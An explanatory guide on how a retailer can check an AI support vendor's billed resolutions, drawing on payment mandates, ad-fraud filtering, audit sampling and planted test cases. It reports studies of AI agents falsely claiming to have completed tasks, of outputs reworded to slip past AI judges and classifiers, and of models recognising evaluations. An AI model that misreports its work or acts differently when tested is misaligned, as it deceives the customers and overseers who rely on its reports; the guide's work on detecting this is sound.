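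Signed payment authorisations also record what someone allowed the agent to do. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a merchant signs a description of the purchase, including the price. The customer can approve that exact purchase, or set limits in advance and let the agent sign a purchase that fits them. One authorisation, called a mandate, goes to the merchant and another goes to the payment firms. Both contain a code computed from the merchant's description, so if someone later changed the price, the code would no longer match.

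The merchant and the payment processor each return a receipt that accepts or rejects the mandate. In a dispute, an investigator can recompute the codes and check that the mandates and receipts describe the same purchase. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which sets out how online shops use mandates, also describes them as stored evidence of the customer's consent. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it requires ordinary code, not a language model, to do the checks.

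AP2 covers purchases, so the retailer would have to adapt the idea for refunds. The retailer could sign an authorisation to refund up to $80 on one order within an hour, and have its payment processor refuse anything outside those limits. The processor would then send a signed receipt directly to the retailer. For billing, this receipt is better evidence than the agent's signature, because the processor earns nothing from the vendor's $1.00 fee. The agent's signature on a false report proves only that the vendor's system sent it, although the vendor could not later deny sending it.

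These standards are unfinished. Meunier and Major's proposal is a working draft that expires in February 2027. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops login standards, announced in April that it would use AP2 and a Mastercard framework as starting points for its own specifications. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, is developing a way for card companies to see what a customer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, said it was unresolved how to confirm that an agent is authorised, and for whom. The retailer can issue job numbers, give the agent its own login and compare the invoice with its ledger before that question is settled.

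## Screening every report for signs of falsehood

The retailer can check 20,000 of its billed cases against a ledger, but the other 40,000 are answers to questions and leave no such record. Having staff read them all at $2.00 each would cost $80,000, twice what the vendor charges for them. Software can read every conversation for much less and score how suspicious each one looks. Ad networks have long screened clicks this way because they seldom have a record that settles whether a click was genuine.

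### How click filters work

The Media Rating Council accredits companies that measure advertising in the United States. Its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) divides invalid traffic by how hard it is to detect. "General" invalid traffic is the kind that software can find with lists and fixed rules. For example, a search engine's crawler includes its name in each request, so a filter only has to look the name up. Other rules reject ads loaded in a space one pixel wide, or traffic from data centres known to be a steady source of fake views.

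"Sophisticated" invalid traffic imitates human activity, as the traffic from Methbot and 3ve did. To find it, a company has to combine several weak signals or have analysts investigate. Accredited companies must remove the general kind, but the Council only encourages them to look for the sophisticated kind.

Many checks look at behaviour. Ivie, Oliveri and Pinelli (2024), in *2024 IVT Interim Updates*, list the speed of clicks, repeats, the intervals between them, outliers and missing data. They also tell companies to check the time between a click and an app install, since a very short gap may mean the click was fake. The retailer could adapt several of these checks.

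| Check on clicks | Possible check on billed answers |
|---|---|
| Many clicks from one device | Many billed cases for one customer or order |
| Clicks at regular intervals | Billed cases at a steady rate all night, when few customers write |
| Install moments after a click | Customer "satisfied" seconds after a very long answer |
| Missing browser details | Missing transcript or job number |
| Sudden jump in clicks | Sudden jump in billed cases without more orders |

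A filter also needs an "unknown" category for cases where there is too little information to judge. Browsers increasingly hide users' internet addresses for privacy, so a missing address may indicate either privacy protection or evasion. In an example from the Council, a company with enough information to judge only 85 of 100 ad views must report the other 15 as unknown instead of counting them as valid. Similarly, if the vendor sends no transcript for 4,000 of the 40,000 answers, the retailer has screened only 90% of the answers.

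Google removes the invalid clicks it catches before billing and credits advertisers "where appropriate and possible" for those it finds later (Sharma, 2026, *We’re introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads*). Some patterns become visible only over longer periods, according to Google's *About invalid traffic*. Another reason for delay, according to the Council, is that removing a disguised click immediately would help fraudsters work out how the filter caught it.

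On November 12, 2026, Google began showing advertisers both amounts on an "Invalid Traffic Overview Card". Osmundson (2026) says in *Google Ads Rolls Out New Invalid Traffic Overview Card* that the savings on the card are estimates. The figures also come from Google, as Dobler (2026) points out in *Google Ads macht ungültigen Traffic in einer Karte sichtbar*, so the card doesn't show how many invalid clicks the filters missed.

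Google freezes a campaign's statistics at the end of the month, so a later credit lowers the advertiser's bill but not the reported number of clicks. If the retailer cancels the fee for a case, it should also remove that case from the resolution rate it uses to judge the agent.

Alexander Tuzhilin, a professor at New York University, examined Google's filters in 2006 as part of the settlement of a lawsuit by advertisers. He concluded that Google's efforts were reasonable, but he also saw the dilemma that Wilbur and Zhu later described. If Google publishes its definition of invalid clicks, fraudsters can work around it, but if Google keeps the definition secret, advertisers can't check it.

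Crediting an advertiser for a fake click doesn't undo the other harm it causes. *Google Ads filters miss fake leads* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of Google's screening happens after the ad has appeared, so bots can still fill in the advertiser's contact forms. Likewise, cancelling a $1.00 fee doesn't help a customer who threw away a receipt because the agent said it wasn't needed.

### AI agents that browse for people

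Click filters long treated automated traffic as worthless because no customer was behind it. But a person can now ask an AI agent to compare running shoes and buy a pair, and the agent may load pages from a data centre, as Methbot did. Scott McDonald of the Advertising Research Foundation warned advertisers that some bots "are likely to be your customers", according to MediaPost's *A2A Marketing Gains Traction, Albeit Conceptually* (2026).

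AI agents still make up a small share of web traffic. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, analysed requests to its customers' websites from July 2025 to June 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that people made 73.4% of the requests, harmful bots 15.4%, useful bots such as search crawlers 9.9%, and AI agents 1.25%. AI traffic grew 82% over the period, while human traffic grew 13%.

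Some of this traffic comes from agentic browsers, in which an AI agent operates web pages for a user. *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that DataDome counted 12.5 million requests from these browsers in August 2026 and 58.2 million in September. Meta's Muse accounted for 19.5 million requests in its first nine days. In a sample of Muse's requests, 99.3% came from cloud or content-delivery systems instead of consumer internet connections. A filter that rejected everything from such systems would block nearly all of Muse's users. The Council's narrower rule covers only addresses that are a consistent source of invalid traffic.

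DataDome benefits if website owners worry about bots, and nobody has independently audited its figures. The figures also depend on where it counts traffic. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and sells bot protection, put bots at 57.4% of requests for web pages in one week of June. DataDome's figure is lower mostly because many of its customers use another filter that removes some bots before they reach DataDome.

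A filter can't accept every visitor that calls itself an AI assistant, because harmful bots use the same names. In a survey by Fingerprint, another company that sells detection tools, 79% of 300 leaders at American financial firms said they had detected such impostors. The signed requests that Meunier and Major propose would help, since an impostor would not have the operator's private key.

The retailer's screening could make similar mistakes. A customer's AI agent might open the support chat, ask a precise question and leave one second after the answer. A rule against unusually fast conversations would flag the case, even though the vendor's agent did what the retailer pays for.

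### Why AI judges miss false reports

Behavioural rules can't establish whether an answer about returns was correct. One way to check is to have another language model, called an AI judge, assess from the transcript whether the agent did its job. Zendesk already uses a similar check for billing. Google uses language models to find ad placements that produce invalid traffic, and reported a 40% reduction in one type of it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Touts New AI To Reduce Invalid Traffic* (2025).

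Advani tested five AI judges on tau2-bench, where the database shows which claims of success are false. The results use AUROC, which is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false report as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

| Detector | AUROC with the whole conversation | Best AUROC under any instructions |
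|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The best result came when Advani removed the agent's closing message before showing Sonnet the conversation. Checklists and step-by-step instructions didn't help much. Some judges also received the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, but Sonnet scored only 0.63.

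Confident wording misled the judges. Advani compared their scores for false successes, where the agent failed but claimed to have succeeded, with their scores for failures that the agents admitted. The judges rated the admitted failure as more suspicious in about 70% to 82% of pairs. An agent that writes "I can't process this refund" reveals its failure to the judge, while a false claim that the refund is complete looks like a message from a successful case.

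Wording can't be the whole explanation, because the judges did little better when given only the customer's requests and the output of the agent's tools. In the AppWorld tests, they had only lists of commands, with no closing messages. They tended to take a long list as a sign of success, even if the agent had only looked things up. When Advani told GPT-4o that lookups alone can't change a record, its AUROC rose from 0.39 to only 0.54.

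All five judges are older than the best models now on sale, which may do better. A judge may also do better with a narrower question, as in OverclaimBench, where it only had to compare the agent's report with a list of unread files. The retailer could give a judge its returns policy and ask whether the agent's answer contradicts it. The retailer should test this on cases where it knows the truth, because Advani's judges failed even when they had the relevant facts.

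### Simple classifiers

Much simpler software did better. Advani trained classifiers that count the words and pairs of words in a conversation. Training on labelled examples sets how much each word or pair raises or lowers the suspicion score. On tasks absent from the training examples, these classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

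They are also fast. One takes about a thousandth of a second per conversation, compared with four seconds for an AI judge. It could score the retailer's 40,000 answers in under a minute, while a judge reading them one at a time would need almost two days.

Because Advani had labelled false successes partly by searching for certain phrases, the classifier might have learned only those phrases. But its score barely changed when Advani hid the 30 most telling terms, so it had apparently learned other signs as well.

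On AppWorld, a classifier that read the agent's commands scored 0.95. It learned to recognise the repeated lookups that typically came before a false claim. But the test compared false successes with failures the agent had admitted, which a vendor wouldn't bill for. A buyer has to distinguish false successes from real ones, so the score of 0.83 is more relevant.

Advani also measured how many false successes each method would catch if staff could review only 10% of conversations. The classifier caught 72%, and half of its flags were correct. The best judge caught 13%, but the comparison is unfair to it because the published rates imply that nearly half of its test cases were false successes, compared with about 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge limited to flagging 10% of its cases would have caught only about a fifth of the false successes. AUROC is a fairer measure because it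 doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier still scores clearly higher on it.

A classifier needs training examples from the kind of work it will check. When Advani trained one on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, the AUROC was only about 0.69. Adding 100 false successes and 100 admitted failures from the new field raised it to 0.83.

The retailer would have to label its own examples, because no database shows which of its 40,000 answers were wrong. If 8% were wrong, staff would have to read about 1,250 randomly chosen answers to find 100 false ones, which would cost $2,500. These figures are illustrative. Even then, the classifier might do worse than Advani's, since a wrong answer about a returns deadline may use almost the same words as a right one.

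### Reading the model's internal activity

A company that runs a model can also examine its internal state, the numbers it computes while it works. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on these numbers instead of on the agent's text. The classifier combines the internal state from the first step of a task, the last few steps, and just before the final report. They tested it on 3,210 runs of three small open models, many of them on Guo and colleagues' tasks with broken tools and missing files. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93.

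Two AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored between 0.72 and 0.84 on the same runs, much better than the judges in Advani's tests. One likely reason is that the honest runs included admitted failures, which are easy to recognise as honest. These admitted failures may also have inflated the figures of 0.91 to 0.93. An invoice should contain only claimed successes, so a buyer's detector would have a harder task.

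This method can also prevent false reports. Xu and colleagues prompted the agent to recheck its work whenever the suspicion score passed a threshold. Under instructions that urged the agent not to give up, this cut the share of misleading reports from Qwen3-8B from 81% to 20%. Instructions to be honest cut the share to 33% without the detector and to 10% with it.

The retailer can't use this method itself, because it sees only the agent's messages and actions. A vendor that runs an open model could, but one that rents a closed model usually has no access to the model's internal activity. The retailer could ask its vendor to install such a detector to improve the service, but it shouldn't accept the detector's scores as proof for billing, because the vendor would control them.

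### What 6,240 flags are worth

Suppose 8% of the 40,000 billed answers are false reports, compared with 5%, or 2,000, in the earlier example. The retailer's detector catches 80% of the false reports and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. All figures are illustrative.

| | False reports | True reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,560 | 3,680 | 6,240 |
| Not flagged | 640 | 33,120 | 33,760 |
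| Total | 3,200 | 36,800 | 40,000 |

Only 41% of the flagged reports are false. The detector correctly clears 90% of the true reports, but there are more than eleven times as many true reports as false ones, so the 10% it wrongly flags outnumber the false reports it catches. If only 5% of the reports were false, the same detector would flag 5,400 reports, and 30% of those would be false. At 2%, the share would fall to 14%. So if a vendor improved its agent, a larger share of the retailer's flags would be wrong.

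Even these error rates are optimistic. A detector with them would typically have an AUROC of about 0.93. In customer service, Advani's classifiers reached that level only on tasks that had also appeared in their training examples.

If the retailer automatically refused to pay for every flagged report, it would withhold $6,240, of which the vendor had honestly earned $3,680. The Council requires measurement companies to keep wrong rejections low and to let legitimate publishers challenge them. An agent vendor would reasonably expect the same.

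A flag can justify a closer look. An employee can compare the answer with the retailer's policy, or the retailer can write to the customer and ask whether the problem is solved. Reviewing all 6,240 flagged cases at $2.00 each would cost $12,480 and recover only $2,560 in fees. But with a $5 penalty for each confirmed false report, the retailer would receive $6.00 for every one it found and spend about $4.88 on reviews to find it, compared with $25 if it read answers at random.

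Some findings can justify refusing payment without a review. If the vendor has billed twice for the same question, or billed for a greeting that the contract excludes, the retailer can refuse because it is applying agreed terms to a known fact. A suspicion score isn't enough on its own, because it is a guess about a fact nobody has checked. The retailer also can't tell from the number of flags how many of the month's reports were false, and needs a random sample to estimate that.

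### When vendors adapt to the detector

A detector can lose accuracy even if nobody tries to evade it. When Advani trained a classifier on conversations from 2024 models and tested it on conversations from newer models, the classifier's AUROC was only 0.73. The newer models' output still contained false claims, but the wording was different. The retailer's vendor could cause the same problem by switching models during the contract.

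Once flags affect payment, the vendor also has a reason to reduce them. Suppose its engineers notice that the retailer more often queries answers containing the word "successfully". They could tell the agent to avoid the word, which would reduce flags without making the answers any more accurate. The vendor could also do this unknowingly, by keeping whichever version of its agent drew fewer queries. Training a model to satisfy an AI judge is even riskier, because Advani's judges treated admitted failures as worse than false successes.

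In a small test of such rewording, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the final messages of 50 admitted failures to claim success, leaving the rest of each conversation unchanged. All 50 were now false reports, but the classifier newly flagged only 10 of them. The same rewording changed the verdicts of each of two AI judges in 11 of 45 cases.

Ad measurement companies try to slow this kind of adaptation with secrecy. The Council tells them to conceal and vary their detection code, and to report disguised traffic as a total for each campaign so that nobody can see which views they caught. It discourages checking every tenth or hundredth view, because fraudsters could discover the pattern. But secrecy makes wrong rejections harder to contest, as Tuzhilin noted about Google.

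The retailer can avoid much of this dilemma by basing payment on the review instead of the flag. It can then show the vendor the wrong answer and the policy it contradicts, without revealing why the software flagged the case. The vendor can contest that evidence and use it to fix the agent. The retailer should retrain its classifier on newly reviewed cases every few months and whenever the vendor changes its model. It should also give weight to signs that the vendor can't change by rewording a message, such as whether the customer asks the same question again.

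## Auditing a sample and planting test cases

The retailer has to review a random sample of answers to measure how common false reports are among all 40,000, not just the flagged ones. It can also send the agent planted cases, which are invented requests with a known correct result. The retailer's figures below are all illustrative.

### Drawing the sample

The retailer should wait until the vendor has sent its invoice and the contract's time window has closed, then draw 400 of the billed answers at random. If the vendor knew the selection earlier, it could give those customers more attention or leave doubtful cases off the bill. Waiting also means the retailer doesn't review cases whose fees the vendor has cancelled.

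A computer program can draw the sample using a starting number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same selection, so the vendor can repeat the draw to check it. CMS runs Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, and its auditors use samples to estimate how much Medicare has overpaid a clinic or supplier. Its *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019) requires them to record the seed. If the retailer chose the seed itself, it could try several and keep the one that made the vendor look worst. To prevent this, the two sides could agree to use the winning numbers of a lottery held after the invoice date as the seed.

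Some wrong answers cost far more than others. Suppose 2,000 of the 40,000 answers concern orders worth more than $300. A simple random sample of 400 would include only about 20 of them, so the retailer might draw 100 from this group and 300 from the other 38,000. CMS allows unequal chances of selection, as long as each chance is known and greater than zero.

The retailer then has to weight the results. If 15 of the 100 costly answers in the sample are false, it estimates 300 false answers in that group. If 23 of the 300 others are false, it estimates about 2,900 in the larger group. Together, these make up 8% of all the answers. Dividing the 38 false answers by 400 would give 9.5%, which is too high because the sample overrepresents costly answers, which are false more often.

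### Reviewing the answers

Reviewers should see the conversation, the retailer's policy and any later messages from the customer, but not the vendor's verdict or the detector's score. Confident wording misled the AI judges in Advani's tests, and it may mislead people too. If reviewers receive only billed answers, they will know that the vendor counted every one as a success. The retailer can prevent this by mixing in unbilled conversations and cutting those transcripts off before the agent passes the customer to staff.

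Two employees should review each answer separately. Suppose that, in a simple random sample of 400, both call 24 answers false and 360 true. They disagree on the other 16, with each calling 8 of them false. They agree on 96% of the answers, but much of that agreement could be luck. Two people who ignored the conversations and each called a random 8% false would still agree about 85% of the time. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

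(0.96 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.73

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If kappa is low, the retailer should reread its contract before blaming the reviewers, because they may disagree about what counts as an answered question. A third person decides the 16 disputed cases. If 8 of those are false, the total of false cases is 32.

Reviewers can also agree and both be wrong, for example if they use the same outdated returns policy. Even small reviewer error rates matter when false answers are rare. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of the true answers, a vendor whose real rate of false answers is 2% will appear to have a rate of about 4%. The retailer can look for reviewer errors by giving reviewers some answers it has already checked carefully.

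### How precise a sample of 400 is

The 32 false reports make up 8% of the sample, but a different draw would probably have given a slightly different figure. The usual formula for a 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share found false and *n* is the number of answers sampled. Here the square root comes to 0.0136, so the margin is about 2.7 percentage points. The interval runs from about 5.3% to 10.7%, or roughly 2,100 to 4,300 of the 40,000 answers. If the retailer repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate. The interval doesn't allow for reviewers' mistakes.

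The table assumes that 8% of each sample is false and that two reviews of an answer cost $4.00.

| Answers sampled | False reports found | 95% interval | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 2.7% to 13.3% | $400 |
| 400 | 32 | 5.3% to 10.7% | $1,600 |
| 1,600 | 128 | 6.7% to 9.3% | $6,400 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many reviews. The largest sample would cost twice the $3,200 in fees at stake that month. But precision depends very little on the size of the invoice, so the retailer could spread 400 reviews over three months and estimate the rate for 120,000 answers at the same cost. It might then take longer, though, to notice that a new model had made the service worse.

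The formula doesn't work when reviewers find no false reports, because it gives a margin of zero. Suppose they review 300 answers and find nothing wrong. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The retailer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate isn't much above 1%, but 1% would still mean 400 false reports a month. Dividing 3 by the number of answers reviewed gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

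### Extending the result to the whole bill

The 32 false reports in the sample account for only $32 in fees. To recover more than that, the retailer has to extend the result to answers that nobody reviewed. Medicare's auditors do this with health-care claims. In a case described by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a contractor found overpayments of $5,850.72 in a sample and used them to estimate a total of $398,737, about 68 times as much.

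Before auditors can extend a sample's result to other claims, a 2003 law requires them to find a sustained or high level of error, or to document that training has failed to correct the errors. In 2019, CMS gave an error rate of at least 50% in an earlier review as an example of a high level. CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023) replaced that figure with a comparison to similar providers. A history of the same billing problem or allegations by a provider's employees can also justify extending a result.

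Error rates in health-care audits can be far above the retailer's 8%. The HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) examined payments that Illinois had made to health plans for people in prison and found improper payments for 48 of the 100 people sampled. It estimated that improper payments totaled at least $9.5 million. LeadingAge's *OIG Audit Finds $19.5 Million in Improper Medicare Payments* (2026) reports that in another OIG audit, 91 of 150 sampled claims for nursing home residents failed, and the office put the improper payments at $19.5 million. That audit came out almost seven years after the period it covered, and a buyer might have changed vendors by then.

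Auditors usually demand less than their best estimate. CMS recommends the lower limit of a one-sided 90% interval, which for the retailer is 8% minus 1.28 × 1.36%, or about 6.3%. The retailer would claim about $2,500 instead of $3,200. In roughly nine audits out of ten, a demand calculated this way is below the true overpayment. A vendor also has less reason to complain that the sample was too small, because a smaller sample lowers the demand. If the retailer had found 8 false reports in a sample of 100 answers, it could claim only about $1,800.

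A law allows Medicare's auditors to extend a sample's result to other claims, but the retailer needs a contract clause to do the same. Fallon Health Weinberg, a health plan, includes the lower-limit rule in its provider manual. The retailer could agree to extend a result only when the lower limit is above 2%. If 12 of 400 sampled reports were false, the lower limit would be about 1.9%, so the vendor would repay only the fees for those 12.

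The retailer could copy two more of CMS's rules. If a provider doesn't produce the records for a sampled claim, CMS counts the claim as overpaid. A vendor that couldn't supply transcripts for 40 of the 400 answers would start with an error rate of 10%. CMS also subtracts underpayments it finds in the sample. These can't occur at a flat fee of $1.00, but a vendor with two prices, like Fin, might have charged $0.99 for an accepted sales prospect instead of $9.99.

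Each sampled answer represents 100 answers on the invoice. If the vendor proves that one of the 32 findings was wrong, the best estimate falls by $100, so the vendor has good reason to contest individual cases that would otherwise be worth a dollar.

### Planting cases with known answers

Reviewers have to work out whether each answer in a random sample was right, but the retailer decides on the correct result of a planted case before sending the request.

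| Planted case | Example | Correct result | What a wrong result reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request that the agent can't fulfil | Cancel an order that has already arrived | The agent refuses or passes the case to staff | The agent claims success after failing |
| Record with a known defect | Check an order that contains a duplicate charge | The agent reports the duplicate | The agent didn't read the record or missed the problem |
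| Duplicate tickets | Ask about the same parcel by chat and by email | The vendor charges one fee | The vendor bills twice for one question |

The retailer can use impossible requests to measure *s*, the share of failures that the agent reports as successes, which it couldn't calculate from the invoice. If the agent claims success on 45 of 100 impossible requests, the 95% interval for *s* is about 35% to 55%. The retailer should plant several kinds of impossible request, because an agent may be honest about one kind of failure and not another, as GPT-5 was in the tests by Guo and colleagues.

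A planted defect is a fair test only if a careful worker would find it. Before running OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues checked that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it. The retailer could ask an employee to check each planted record in the same way.

Duplicate tickets mainly test the vendor's billing software. If that software always charges separately for chat and email, one pair will reveal it.

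Occasional errors take more cases to find. If the agent gets a share *r* of the planted cases wrong, the chance it gets all *n* of them right is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The table shows how many cases the retailer needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

| Share of planted cases the agent gets wrong | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Planted cases can't show what share of the whole bill is false, because the retailer decides how many difficult requests to send. They are better for finding common or systematic faults. The contract should let the retailer send planted cases without notice, and the retailer should remove them from the invoice and from the agent's resolution rate.

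### Honey's alleged treatment of testers

The main weakness of planted cases is that the tested party may recognise them. A recent dispute in advertising concerns Honey, a free browser extension that looks for coupons while people shop online. Honey can earn affiliate commissions, but affiliate networks require such extensions to "stand down" (not show their own link) if another affiliate has already sent the shopper to the store.

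In the *Second Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in January, online creators allege that PayPal designed Honey to follow this rule when the user looked like a tester and to ignore it for ordinary shoppers. They allege that Honey stood down if the account was less than 30 days old, if it had fewer than 65,000 reward points, or if the browser held a cookie showing that the user had logged in to an affiliate network's tools. People who check affiliates have reason to use those tools, unlike ordinary shoppers.

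The complaint cites *Honey's Dieselgate* (Edelman, 2025). Edelman, who works for a company that monitors affiliates, first tried an account with few points, and Honey stood down. Edelman then altered the data sent to the extension so that the account appeared to have tens of thousands of points, and Honey showed its link despite the rule. When Edelman added a login to an affiliate network's portal, Honey stood down again. Edelman also found matching rules in Honey's code and settings, so the results are unlikely to be a coincidence. The threshold of 65,000 points, worth $650 in gift cards, would have excluded most testers who had no money for purchases.

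PayPal replied in Hello Partner's *PayPal responds to Honey stand down allegations and Rakuten removal* (2026) that the code dated from before it bought Honey and appeared to affect less than 0.1% of Honey's traffic. The company said it had discovered the code only recently and had since deactivated it.

Edelman's *In Reply to Honey's Response* agreed that the code was old but pointed out that its settings had changed long after the purchase. In June 2022, most stores had no points threshold, but by October 2025 the usual threshold was 65,000 points. The 0.1% figure is also hard to interpret without a date. According to PPC Land (2026), the settings were on a remote server, so PayPal could change how many shoppers they affected without updating the extension.

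*Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, June 2026) allowed the case to continue. A judge deciding such a motion assumes the factual allegations are true, so the order is not a finding that PayPal did what the creators allege.

eBay's two largest affiliates also hid from testers by avoiding planting cookies on computers at eBay's headquarters, according to Edelman. Volkswagen's cars contained code that recognised an emissions test and turned on the pollution controls only while the test ran, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, notes that regulators used standardised tests in controlled settings, which gave carmakers an opportunity to cheat.

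Recent AI models also increasingly show signs of detecting when someone is evaluating them. An agent might therefore behave better on a planted case even if nobody at the vendor intended it to.

### Building tests from real work

A test customer can be easy to spot because the account may be new, with no past orders, and the messages may come from the retailer's own office. Edelman found that Honey's code checked whether a user's email address contained the word "test".

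The retailer should therefore build its planted cases from real conversations. It can choose past questions at random, change the names, order numbers and dates, and send them from accounts with a normal purchase history. Employees who shop with the retailer could volunteer their own accounts. The requests should keep the customers' spelling mistakes and arrive at the hours when customers usually write. For impossible requests, the retailer can use ones that its staff had to refuse.

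The random sample doesn't have this weakness, because the retailer chooses the conversations after the agent has finished them. It can also show whether the agent treats planted cases differently. Suppose the agent gives false reports in 2% of 200 planted cases copied from ordinary questions, but in 8% of the 400 sampled answers. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The retailer should then use the sampled rate for billing and find out what gave its planted cases away before sending any more.

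## Choosing a third-party verifier and testing it

The retailer saves $1.00 whenever its own reviewers call a case false, so the vendor has some reason to distrust the retailer's audits. Both sides may find it easier to accept a third-party verifier, an outside firm paid to check reported work. A verifier can also help if the retailer has no trained reviewers or if the vendor hosts the customer database. It is much less useful for the 20,000 billed changes that the retailer can match against its own ledger.

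Outside checking can easily cost more than it saves. At an illustrative $0.05 a case, a verifier would charge $3,000 a month to check all 60,000 cases, which is what the retailer would overpay if 5% of them were false. The retailer also couldn't see how good the verifier's judgements were. Wilbur and Zhu recommended a neutral auditor for click filters, but advertisers learned in a dispute that began in 2025 that they can't easily tell how hard an auditor works.

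### Ads shown to known bots

On March 28, 2025, Adalytics, a firm that helps brands analyse where their ads appear, published *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, a study of three bots that crawl the web for harmless purposes such as research and security checks. The study uses the bots' records of the pages they loaded. No person made any of those visits, so every ad in the records had gone to a bot.

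The first bot, HTTP Archive, identifies itself as a bot to each website, and its label has been on the advertising industry's list of known bots since 2013. The second, URLScan, inspects suspicious websites and usually presents itself as an ordinary browser. The third, run by a company Adalytics did not name, also poses as an ordinary browser. Together, the records covered more than two million websites and over seven years of crawling.

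These records included ads from thousands of brands. Many of the ads appeared to be protected by DoubleVerify or Integral Ad Science (IAS), two firms that advertisers pay to detect bots. For example, the code that delivered some US Navy ads included a reference to a charge for DoubleVerify's bot avoidance. Other ads had passed through companies that had announced partnerships with a third such firm, HUMAN Security.

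Adalytics could also read the labels from a tool that IAS sells to publishers, which marks each visitor as a bot or a human. In samples from 2022 to 2024, the tool marked the openly declared bot as human about 17% of the time (16% in the detailed results). In samples from 2019 to 2024, it marked URLScan as human 77% of the time. The labels were also inconsistent. During one URLScan visit to a Swiss news site, the tool marked the visitor as a bot 40 times and as human 17 times. HTTP Archive visited The Washington Post's site every month from January 2022 to August 2024, and the tool marked it as human in 22 of those 32 months.

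In AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?*, several people in the industry suggested that verifiers might check only a sample of traffic, or let some bots through to train their software. A bot detection specialist replied that neither practice would explain such inconsistency over three years, and called it a "detection failure".

The samples contained no human visitors, so they can't show how often IAS's tool mistakes people for bots. They also can't show what share of all ads goes to bots, and Adalytics wrote that it made no claims about scale, intent or fault.

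### DoubleVerify's reply

DoubleVerify responded the same day. In its *Statement on Adalytics’ GIVT Report* (2025), it wrote that it had correctly identified the bot in every example it had seen before publication. When DoubleVerify identifies a bot, it removes the ad view from the billable count it reports to the advertiser. The company also accused Adalytics of using such reports to sell services that compete with DoubleVerify's.

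Ten days later, DoubleVerify (2025) published a review of the 115 examples in the study.

| DoubleVerify's finding | Examples |
|---|---|
| No sign that DoubleVerify was measuring the ad | 62 |
| Matched to its records, and detected as a bot after the ad was served | 43 |
| Too old to check, because it had deleted the data | 10 |

More than 90% of the examples involved URLScan, which doesn't identify itself as a bot and isn't on the industry's list of known bots. DoubleVerify therefore objected to Adalytics' emphasis on declared bots, which are much easier to catch. It also wrote that the code mentioning its bot-avoidance filter came from the advertisers' buying platforms. In at least one case, that code appeared even though the advertiser hadn't turned on the filter. All 27 examples from 2024 came from tests or from campaigns where the filter was off or unavailable.

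DoubleVerify estimated that easily identified bots get past its filter in less than 0.3% of ad views because of technical limits, and said it removes those views from the count afterwards. For an advertiser that buys ten million views, that could mean up to 30,000 views served to bots. Adalytics could therefore find many real examples of ads served to bots even if DoubleVerify's estimate is right.

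DoubleVerify's reply is a good answer for the 43 matched examples if the company's records are accurate. But DoubleVerify was checking its own work, and the body that accredits it did not test the individual examples. The reply also doesn't apply to IAS, whose tool produced the most damaging figures. IAS disputed the findings separately.

### Detected, served and charged

The two companies were partly arguing about different things. DoubleVerify made a similar point when it distinguished blocking a bot from detecting one in the corrections it sent to The Wall Street Journal, which had covered the study. An advertiser also needs to know whether it paid for ads shown to the bot.

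| Question | Adalytics' evidence | DoubleVerify's answer | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the verifier detect the bot? | IAS's publisher tool marked many known bots as human | Yes, in all 43 examples it could match | Whether an outsider would find the same in its records |
| Did the bot still get the ad? | Yes, in the bots' own records | Yes, in those 43 examples | How often this happens |
| Did the advertiser pay? | Clients' logs and invoices "suggested" that some did | It removes detected views from the billable count | Whether advertisers' final bills reflected this |

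A verifier can detect a bot without stopping an ad from reaching it. DoubleVerify and HUMAN supply lists and warnings, but the platforms that buy and sell the ad decide whether to use them, according to the Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025). In April 2023, for instance, IAS's tool correctly marked URLScan as a bot on Tripadvisor's Singapore site, but the bot still received an Air New Zealand ad. The Council doesn't require verifiers to block bots before an ad is served.

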